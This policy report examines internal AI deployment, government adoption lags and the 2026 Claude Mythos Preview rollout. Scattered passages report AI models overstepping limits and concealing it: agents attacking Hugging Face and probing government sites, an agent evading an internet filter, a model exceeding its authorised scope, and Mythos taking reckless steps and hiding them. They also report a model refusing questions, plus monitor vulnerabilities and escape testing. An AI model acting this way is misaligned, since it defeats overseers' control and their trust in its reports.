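Anthropic has built a large system to watch its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

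These figures show that people can read only a tiny fraction of the agents' work, but not how much the monitors miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

AI could also reduce these delays. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers on empirical problems first, including better ways to check AI systems' work and detect scheming. Progress on these problems would make it easier to trust agents with harder ones later. The approach is promising, but the early work still needs people who can judge whether a new checking method works.

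### Competition from capabilities research

A company can also give its agents work other than alignment research. During a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic cautions that safety work may take many hours of researchers' time but little computing power, so the figures could understate its safety effort.

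If the agents were divided in the same proportions as the computing power, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would be working on safety. Anthropic has not published the actual number, which could be quite different. A share of 12% would be far larger than in Cotra's hypothetical company, which assigned 100 of its 100,000 AI researchers (0.1%) to safety. But most of the agents would still be making models more capable or supporting that work.

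A fixed share may not be enough if AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose that without AI, a developer would need 24 months to build its next generation of models, and alignment researchers would need 24 months to make it safe. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and alignment research 1.5 times as fast, the developer will finish in 12 months and the alignment researchers in 16, four months too late.

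*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace. Benchmarks of what a model can do cannot show either.

IFP suggests that if automated research crossed an agreed danger threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The first would help governments catch up, and the second would give alignment researchers more computing power. Somebody would still have to set the threshold and find out when a company had crossed it.

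### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can lose the use of its own models. OpenAI imposed the first restrictions after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Early in August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

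These pauses were short. Six days after the large run restarted, OpenAI began to release Astra.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

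Automated alignment research requires tool use, because a model that can only answer questions cannot run experiments. A researcher could still ask such a model for ideas, or give the work to an older model that the pause did not cover. Relying on these alternatives would be a real but limited loss, since models well behind the best have already produced useful results.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it does not appear to have announced that it has met this condition. In late September it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. On 6 October OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, but these do not show that the pause was over, because the model may have produced them earlier.

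In the starting example, a pause would have to last more than 11 months for coordination tools to come first. OpenAI's August pauses were much shorter, and nobody outside the company can say how long the September one will last. Pauses may become more common as models become more dangerous, and the most capable models are the most likely to cause them. Alignment researchers could then be working with models one generation behind those they are trying to make safe.

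### Does EU law cover internal use?

Law could also slow developers, but only if it applies to internal deployment. Pistillo, who also worked on the paper by Stix and colleagues, says it is an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers it.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers developers' internal use of models starts with its scope. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include a company's own use of it. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and some systems elsewhere if their output is used in the EU. A model used in a Californian office to write part of a product for customers in Paris might fall under this last provision.

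The counterargument relies on two exceptions. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that training the next model is research and that a model that helps with it is therefore exempt.

The first exception seems hard to claim if staff also use the model for legal work or customer support, because it contains the word "sole". Kwon and Casper read it narrowly for this reason. On their reading, a model used only for alignment experiments would have one of the better claims to be exempt. That would be convenient for alignment researchers, but regulators would know little about a system that might be influencing its own successors.

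The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of serious risk. When a company puts a model on the market, the code requires a detailed report that includes how the company has used the model to develop other models. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework, although the company must report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

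### Gaps in American law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state a summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar provisions.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the laws as of January 2026. The laws use undefined terms such as "extensively" to decide when internal use counts. The laws also rely on periodic reports, although companies change internal models continuously. Finally, regulators have no independent way to find out which models a company has or whether its summary is accurate.

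If a company gives staff a new model snapshot every two weeks, a quarterly summary has to cover about six of them, and neither law specifies which changes require an earlier update. A company could give its agents much broader permissions in the first week of a quarter and not report it until three months later.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and protects whistleblowers, while New York gives them 72 hours and requires developers to register, but has no whistleblower protection. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let federal regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But regulators could enforce the bill's rules only after a company released a system, so a company could avoid enforcement by not releasing its best model.

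According to Kwon and Casper, none of these laws requires a company to get approval before using a model internally. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, for which companies must submit detailed plans in advance. Governments may eventually learn more about internal use through the existing laws, but the laws will probably do little to slow it.

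### What companies could disclose

Even the public evidence about AI's role in research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and recommends collecting data more systematically.

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers report on any model they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. If released models were exempt, a company could avoid reporting on a model's role in research by releasing it.

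Their proposals cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a developer would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, whether agents usually work without human direction for minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also describe how it has tested its safeguards, how many employees can use the models and which uses it forbids. It would publish test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever was sooner.

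With this information, outsiders could estimate the developer's lag much more accurately. They could see when agents began doing safety research and how much of it people still checked. The date of first internal use would fill most of the gaps in the table of models above, and publishing it after the model's release seems unlikely to reveal much to a competitor.

Some of the other information is more sensitive. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to automated research, competitors may feel pressure to do the same. Details of its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish summaries and give the details only to regulators and trusted outside experts, under confidentiality agreements.

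METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early example of how that might work. The evaluators learned a great deal, but the public received their conclusions with little of the supporting evidence. A government that wanted to use those conclusions in negotiations over a slowdown would have to persuade its rival to trust METR too.

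## Where the time goes when a government adopts an AI model

A developer's staff can start using a model while it is still in training. Most government agencies have to wait until it is on sale, though a few test models before release. An agency then has to find money, sign a contract, approve the system's security, connect it to data, train staff and satisfy its lawyers before any decision can depend on it. The total government lag of 24 months in the starting example was only an illustration.

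The United States publishes enough information to show where some of the time goes. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the obstacles in civilian agencies, and dates are available for several models that reached the Defense Department. These dates suggest that an agency's first frontier model takes a long time to arrive, while a newer version of a model it already has can follow within weeks.

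Suppose the treaty office belongs to the US State Department and wants a model to compare forty governments' comments on a draft clause.

### Money and contracts

Federal agencies start preparing a budget 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so they began work on the budget for the year starting in October 2027 around April 2026. If the treaty office realised in June 2026 that models could do this work, it might have missed that budget and have to wait 28 months for the next one, which starts in October 2028. An office that can request funding only when budget preparation begins waits 18 to 30 months, depending on when it has the idea. It also has to predict what AI will be able to do by then, and Brookings doubts that anyone can.

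Agencies can sometimes get around this. A few chatbot licences may fit within an office's existing budget. Agencies can also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund that has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. It has supported $51 million of AI projects, with more than a third of that going to the State Department to use generative AI for diplomacy. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans and usually have to repay the money out of later savings or budgets.

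Next, the agency signs a contract. Federal purchasing rules can then make it hard to change the product quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA) now negotiates some prices for the whole government. In August 2025 it agreed with OpenAI on a lower price for ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. An agency that uses such a deal does not have to negotiate its own price. If the contract also covers the supplier's future models, the agency does not have to negotiate again when a better one comes out.

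### Security approval

Two security checks follow. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services for the whole government, and a supplier must submit a large package of evidence at the start. The agency then decides whether to grant an authority to operate (ATO), its formal permission to run the system on its own networks with its own data. The ATO rests on a security assessment done at one point in time, and a major change to the system usually triggers a new one. This works reasonably well for software that changes every few years, but AI suppliers may replace a model every few months.

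Some suppliers don't apply for FedRAMP approval. Vaintrob, whose essay on slow government adoption supports the argument from delay, mentions that the GSA wanted to use Cursor, a popular code editor with AI built in. It chose another assistant because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek approval in the near future.

Brookings gives no typical duration for either check, but in one case approval came 18 months after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models received FedRAMP "High" approval for its government cloud in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The review itself may have taken only part of that time.

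The government is trying to speed this up with FedRAMP 20x, a new version of the process. It is meant to drop the requirements that a supplier find an agency sponsor and build a separate product for the government.

### Data, staff and lawyers

Even an approved model is of little use to the treaty office without access to its archive of earlier rounds. Government data is often sensitive, scattered across systems with different rules, or still on paper. Vaintrob gives the example of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which wanted to build a tool to help it navigate the GSA's main portal. This seemingly simple project would probably have taken years, because people would first have had to map every database by hand and describe each column's contents.

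Few federal employees have the skills for such work. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs posted since 2016, and only about 1,600 of them (just under 3%) explicitly mentioned AI skills. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such jobs, but they posted only 160 between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026. When the government cut its workforce in early 2025, many of its AI specialists had worked there for less than a year, which made them easier to dismiss.

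The people who remain may have little reason to take risks. Technologists who had successfully expanded pilot projects told Brookings that having a supervisor who gave them room to experiment mattered a great deal. Orders from the White House also helped them justify taking risks. However, the Trump administration has linked AI to job cuts, which could make staff reluctant to help introduce a system that might replace them.

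How much legal review a tool needs depends on its use. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new chatbot may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and getting it takes six to nine months. The treaty office could probably avoid this, because the tool's users are its own staff. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the system's output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Agencies have to report how they tested such a system, what harm it might do, how they monitor it and how people can appeal the decision. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, agencies left out some of this information. They may have done some of the checks without reporting them, but the figure suggests that the rules delay deployment less than a reader of the rules would expect.

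### What each new model repeats

The stages differ in how much of the work an agency has to do again when a better model appears:

| Stage | Known duration | Repeated for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Starts 18 months before the fiscal year | Not if the money covers AI services in general |
| Contract | Varies | Not if the contract covers future models |
| Security approval | 18 months from GPT-4's release to FedRAMP High in one case | Partly, because a major change triggers a new assessment |
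| Data access | Can take years | Mostly not |
| Staff training | Varies | Partly, if the new model works differently |
| Legal review | 6–9 months for a survey of the public | Mainly if the use changes |
| Reliance | Varies | Yes, because staff have to test the new model |

Most of the slow stages are needed only once. Suppose setup takes 21 of the 24 months in the starting example, and approving and testing a particular model takes the other 3. If the treaty office had already completed the setup for an older model, it could use the new one for coordination work at month 3. Alignment research would still become usable at month 13, 10 months after the coordination tools.

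This gives an agency a reason to adopt today's models even for dull work. But the agency gains much less if its rules treat every new model as a new system. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches all its intended users. Staff could then keep testing new models without ever relying on one.

### What the federal inventories show

Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings compared the inventories for 2023 to 2025 and drew on job listings, official memos, public submissions and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. Reported uses grew from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, and the number of agencies reporting any rose from 21 to 41.

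The growth was uneven:

| Size of agency | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 | Share of all uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (15,000 staff or more) | 114 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000–14,999) | 32 | 48 | 22% |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 | 2% |

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses in each of the three years. This is partly because a health system with hundreds of hospitals has more tasks to automate than a small commission, but small agencies also have fewer people who can experiment.

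The counts overstate how much the government depends on AI. Among the uses whose status agencies disclosed, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not started. Agencies also report their own uses, and some listed ordinary statistical software as AI. Clearer reporting instructions probably also account for some of the growth in the counts.

The number of high-impact uses comes closest to measuring reliance. Agencies reported 445 of them in 2025, about 12% of the total. This count is rough because agencies interpret the definition of high-impact differently and some of these systems were not yet in use. According to Brookings, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the central guidance on AI did not fully address privacy risks.

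The inventories may also miss the uses that matter most for an agreement to slow AI. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security uses.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The strongest evidence against a long government lag comes from the military. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to get the latest models to staff within 30 days of public release. Meeting this target is supposed to be a main criterion when the department buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in a statute, and the department wants its components to accept one another's security approvals quickly.

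The same memo shows why orders may not be enough. It gave the department's components 30 days to hand over up-to-date catalogues of their data, even though a May 2021 memo had already required them to keep such catalogues.

By May 2024, Microsoft had spent 18 months bringing GPT-4 to its Top Secret cloud, which is cut off from the internet, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). People often contrast this figure with the 30-day target, but it includes about four months of work before GPT-4's public release. The system went live 14 months after the release. Gizmodo reported at the time that it still needed testing and accreditation by the intelligence agencies, and the service received its Top Secret authorisation only in early 2025.

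The next comparison is much more favourable to the government. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025. Microsoft made it available in both classified clouds five weeks later, on 15 January 2026 (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026).

| Model and system | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud | Public release to going live | About 14 months |
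| OpenAI service in the Top Secret cloud | GPT-4's release to authorisation | 22–25 months |
| GPT-5.2 in the Secret and Top Secret clouds | Public release to availability | 35 days |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement to launch | 203 days |

Microsoft had already built and secured the classified clouds when GPT-5.2 appeared, which probably explains most of the difference. The 35 days narrowly missed the department's target, but the memo was only six days old, so this case is weak evidence of whether the order worked.

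The last row is a better test. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for using commercial AI models on sensitive but unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department announced in February that ChatGPT would join, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it to arrive in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August.

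A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous". One agency had to build a separate environment, find the computing power, and work out who the users would be and what data they would need. The National Security Agency meanwhile looked for ways an attacker might break in or the model might escape.

GPT-5.4 was the version available at launch. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said staff would "soon" get GPT-5.6, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues had already published results from a version of GPT-5.6 in July, so the department appears to have missed its 30-day target for that model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three days after the launch.

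This was the first OpenAI model on the platform, so the delay includes setup work the department should not have to repeat. If the next OpenAI models arrive within a few weeks of release, the target will look much more realistic.

A dispute over contract terms can prevent a government from adopting a model. Officials had said that Anthropic's Claude would also join GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled that this was illegal, but Claude was still not on the platform when ChatGPT was added.

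### What 1.6 million users do

GenAI.mil also shows that a government can give many people access quickly. More than a million people had used it within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. After six months, the department put the total at over 1.6 million, out of more than three million staff.

The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that 1.5 million people use the platform every day, which is hard to reconcile with the department's own figures. If each of them sent one prompt every working day, they would send 30 million in four weeks, but the department counted only "tens of millions" in the first six months. Sixty million prompts, for example, would be about 38 for each of the 1.6 million users. Many of them have probably tried the platform only a few times.

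Some of them had little choice, because the Navy made GenAI.mil its required platform for this kind of work and gave its commands until 30 April to move to it, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Such an order can remove much of the delay in access, but it can't make people trust what the model writes.

Most of the known uses are office work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told a conference that staff use the platform to write job descriptions and reports to Congress (DefenseScoop, 2026). He said a report that would otherwise take 200 staff hours could take five. About 50,000 people, roughly 3% of the users, had signed up for training.

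The department told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. It said a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. If that is accurate, the work went at least four times as fast, and it produced a document that other people had to act on. But the order was for an exercise, and the department did not report how good it was or how much the writers had to correct.

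Other officials have used AI for much more serious work. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US military used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro. The public does not know how much any decision depended on Claude. Still, the reports suggest that a government can use frontier models in operations long before most of its offices have adopted them.

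### Do the tools reach the negotiators?

An agreement to slow AI would probably involve the State Department and the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports, as well as the military. But most federal AI spending has gone to the military. Vaintrob reports that the Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, although it has historically made up less than half of federal IT spending.

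The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, as well as its grant for AI in diplomacy. Its staff have access to AI, and some may have used it to prepare for negotiations. But neither Brookings nor Vaintrob describes a negotiation in which the department relied on AI. Agencies can leave national security uses out of the inventories, so some uses may be missing from them.

Classification is another obstacle. GenAI.mil handles sensitive unclassified material, but American instructions for talks with China about AI would probably be secret, so a negotiator who wanted a model's help with them would need one on a classified network. Microsoft's classified clouds now offer such models. The treaty office would still need its own permission to use them, a connection to its archive, and staff with the right security clearances.

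Vaintrob would give priority to agencies like these. She thinks AI could help the State Department analyse intelligence and negotiate and enforce treaties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could use it to monitor compliance with export controls automatically, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could use it to test new AI systems quickly. All three agencies would be useful for an agreement to limit large training runs, since someone would have to negotiate it, track the chips and check the models.

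A few well-equipped offices could therefore matter more than another million users, though they may depend on slower agencies for data.

### How to shorten the delay

Vaintrob thinks many reforms would make adoption both faster and safer. For procurement, she suggests standard contract terms, a faster route for systems the government has already vetted, and letting one agency reuse another's security approval. With this last change, if the approval took six months and another department had already done most of the work, the treaty office might need only a few weeks to check what was different about its own use.

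She would also pay technical staff more, speed up their hiring and security clearances, and give existing staff time to experiment with low-risk uses. These people could connect a model to the treaty archive and judge whether a supplier's product was any good. Many federal AI projects depend on outside help. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the developer.

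Better data systems would take longer, but they would help with every later model. Vaintrob recommends standard ways to store data and to control which AI systems can see it. She also recommends building places to test advanced agents safely, because agents that act on their own may be especially hard to fit into government systems.

None of this solves the budget problem. Brookings suggests addressing it with more flexible funds that agencies can share, and a shorter gap between planning and receiving the money. Congress would have to agree, and it recently let the existing shared fund's authority lapse for two months.

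AI might shorten the security stage too. Edwards (2026) reported in July, in *Cameron Stanley*, that the Defense Department has been testing agents that could do some of the paperwork for an ATO. That could save months if the bottleneck is writing the documents, but less time if it is having experts judge them.

Vaintrob also wants people outside government to prepare in case the government remains slow to adopt AI. They could form emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice. The teams would bring tested tools and instructions for installing those tools as safely as possible. For a treaty, one of the tools might be a system that verifies what chips are doing. She also suggests building up independent auditors and institutions in other countries, such as the UK or the Netherlands, in case the US government can't do the work itself.

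An emergency team could take over much of the technical work once officials decided they needed help, which is also when officials are most likely to relax the usual rules. But the team couldn't create an archive or win a rival's trust in a week.

### The risks of haste

Vaintrob thinks slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later, for instance after a major cyberattack. She expects rushed adoption to be more dangerous the later it happens, because the models will be more capable and more likely to act on their own, and because there may be fewer companies to buy from, which would reduce the government's bargaining power.

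The Defense Department is already hurrying without such a crisis. Its January memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Suppose outside researchers usually need 60 days to find a serious fault in a new model. A department that meets the 30-day target would have been using the model for a month by then, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of users. The fault may do little harm in a chatbot that drafts travel forms, but it could do a great deal in an agent with access to military networks.

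Vaintrob cites a study of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. It found that staff often couldn't provide that oversight, so the policies could make a faulty system look legitimate without making it safer. A tired treaty lawyer who has to approve the forty entries in the chatbot's table by midnight might also fail to check them properly.

Critics think Vaintrob underestimates the downsides of adoption. In a forum discussion of her essay, one commenter argued that a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, because doing so would hurt the government too. He compared AI to Microsoft Office, which governments rely on so heavily that officials would find it hard to ban even if it turned out to be dangerous. He also pointed out that government contracts give AI companies more money to build the next model.

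Vaintrob shares the worry about dependence, but thinks the dependence would be worse if the government had no expertise of its own or bought from only one company. She expects government contracts to have little effect on the pace of development, because private customers spend much more. The dispute with Anthropic somewhat supports her view of dependence, since the Defense Department was willing to cut off a major supplier when it had others to turn to. But replacing one supplier is much easier than agreeing to a limit that would affect all of them.

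Adoption could also encourage a race. Vaintrob warns that other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and she recommends uses of AI that benefit several countries over purely military ones. The January memo instead calls military AI a race and says that "speed wins". In the two-country example, a country goes slow only if it thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that its rival will too. A Chinese official who read the memo might well lower their estimate of the chance that the United States will go slow, even though the memo is about using AI, not building superintelligence.

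The commenter's deeper objection was that governments lack the will to regulate AI, and that becoming more competent would not change this. Vaintrob replied that they need both will and competence. She thinks they are not on track to be competent enough, while their will could still change unpredictably. If it changed suddenly, perhaps after an accident, the treaty office would have to work with the systems it had already connected and the staff who had already learned to use them.

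## Claude Mythos Preview: how one model reached US agencies in 2026

The treaty office is a hypothetical example, but Anthropic and several journalists have published enough to date the steps by which a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached US agencies. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, so agencies that defend or attack computer networks had an unusually strong reason to want it quickly.

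### From the first staff to the first agencies

Early in Claude Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

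A government agency may spend months on the equivalent approval. But Anthropic also admits that it found problems in its own safety processes after staff had started using the model. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as saying that it came to use the model quite broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to conceal having done so.

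Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after its staff began using it. The company decided against a general release because the model's skill at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Some government bodies had already tested the model for Anthropic, but the system card does not name them.

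The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using the model within two weeks of the announcement, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, was reportedly testing it.

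The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) waited much longer. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps protect banks and power plants. On 21 April it still had no access, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. It got full access in June, about a week before two unnamed people, one of them a US official, described the change in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official added that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

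The June dates in the table are approximate, because Defense One's source gave only a rough date.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since first internal use | Time since announcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get an early version | 24 February | – | – | Anthropic |
| Announcement and restricted release | 7 April | 6 weeks | – | Anthropic |
| NSA is using the model | By 21 April | At most 8 weeks | At most 2 weeks | Two unnamed sources |
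| CAISI is testing the model | By 21 April | At most 8 weeks | At most 2 weeks | Press reports |
| CISA still has no access | 21 April | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | Two unnamed sources |
| CISA gets full access | Around the second week of June | About 15 weeks | About 9 weeks | Two unnamed sources |
| CISA still lacks White House guidance | Mid-June | About 16 weeks | About 10 weeks | One unnamed official |

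Fifteen weeks is short compared with the 24 months in the starting example, but it covers only access, the second of the five stages from capability to reliance. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, and these reports do not show that any agency's decisions depended on it.

By the time CISA got Mythos Preview, Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5. If time horizons double every four months, a model that is 15 weeks behind has a time horizon shorter by a factor of about 1.8.

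### Anthropic chose who got access

Agencies need funding, a contract and security approval before they can use a model that is on general sale. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so Anthropic also had to choose which agencies could use it.

Anthropic gave the model to around 40 organisations and named 12 of them. The list in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* consists of Anthropic itself, the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. No government body is on the list, although one of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed recipients. Choosing companies makes some sense for fixing software, because Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows itself, while CISA mostly has to get other organisations to install the repair.

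Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials, including at CISA, on the model's abilities before the launch (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). CISA therefore knew of these abilities about two months before it could use the model.

CISA was also in a weak position to press for access. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios says it is unclear whether this turmoil slowed the agency down.

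On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, some of them in additional countries. CISA got access shortly afterwards.

### The budget office's denial

The White House also sent mixed signals. In mid-April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He works at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and use of technology. He wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies".

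iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access* sounds more definite than the email, which promised no access and gave no timetable. On 17 April an OMB spokesperson denied that access was coming from OMB at all. "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies," the spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, and added that OMB was not working on any change of policy.

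Both statements could be true if OMB was studying safeguards but had not decided to let anyone use the model. But an agency official who read both would not have known whether to start preparing. Meanwhile, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating for access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was holding its own talks. Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on the day of OMB's denial.

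The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the UK's AI Security Institute, whose job includes testing frontier models. CAISI, which does similar work in the US, was reportedly testing the model too. But CISA, the main US civilian cyber agency, did not have the model in April, when the British government did. CISA needs the model for its own operations, and users of that kind waited longer than testers.

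### The supply-chain-risk designation

Relations with the Defense Department were much worse. In February, the department had moved to cut off Anthropic after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March, a week after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation allowed the department to bar Anthropic's products from its contracts, including subcontractors' work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to remove Anthropic's tools within six months.

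If Axios's sources are right, the NSA was using Anthropic's best model while its parent, the Defense Department, argued in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. Platformer reported in April that a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued, which may have made it easier for the NSA to use the model. The NSA's use shows that an agency with a strong enough need can sometimes get around its leadership's objections. Less powerful agencies may have been more reluctant to try.

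Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently barred the government from enforcing the first designation, which was made under a law about the risk that an adversary might compromise a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

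On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm. The department had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

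The ruling applies to the Defense Department's contracts, so it does not stop a civilian agency such as CISA from using Claude. But it creates a wider problem for any government that wants to adopt AI. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reasoning, a department could treat such a model as a security risk and lose access to it, even if it performs the department's task well.

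Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). By then, the legal dispute had lasted more than eight months, about four times as long as CISA's wait after the April announcement.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed an executive order in June that could help agencies get such models earlier. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies run classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others. Because the threshold is based on cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at drafting treaties would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

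The scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This access therefore starts before a restricted release like Project Glasswing, which may come well before the public can use the model.

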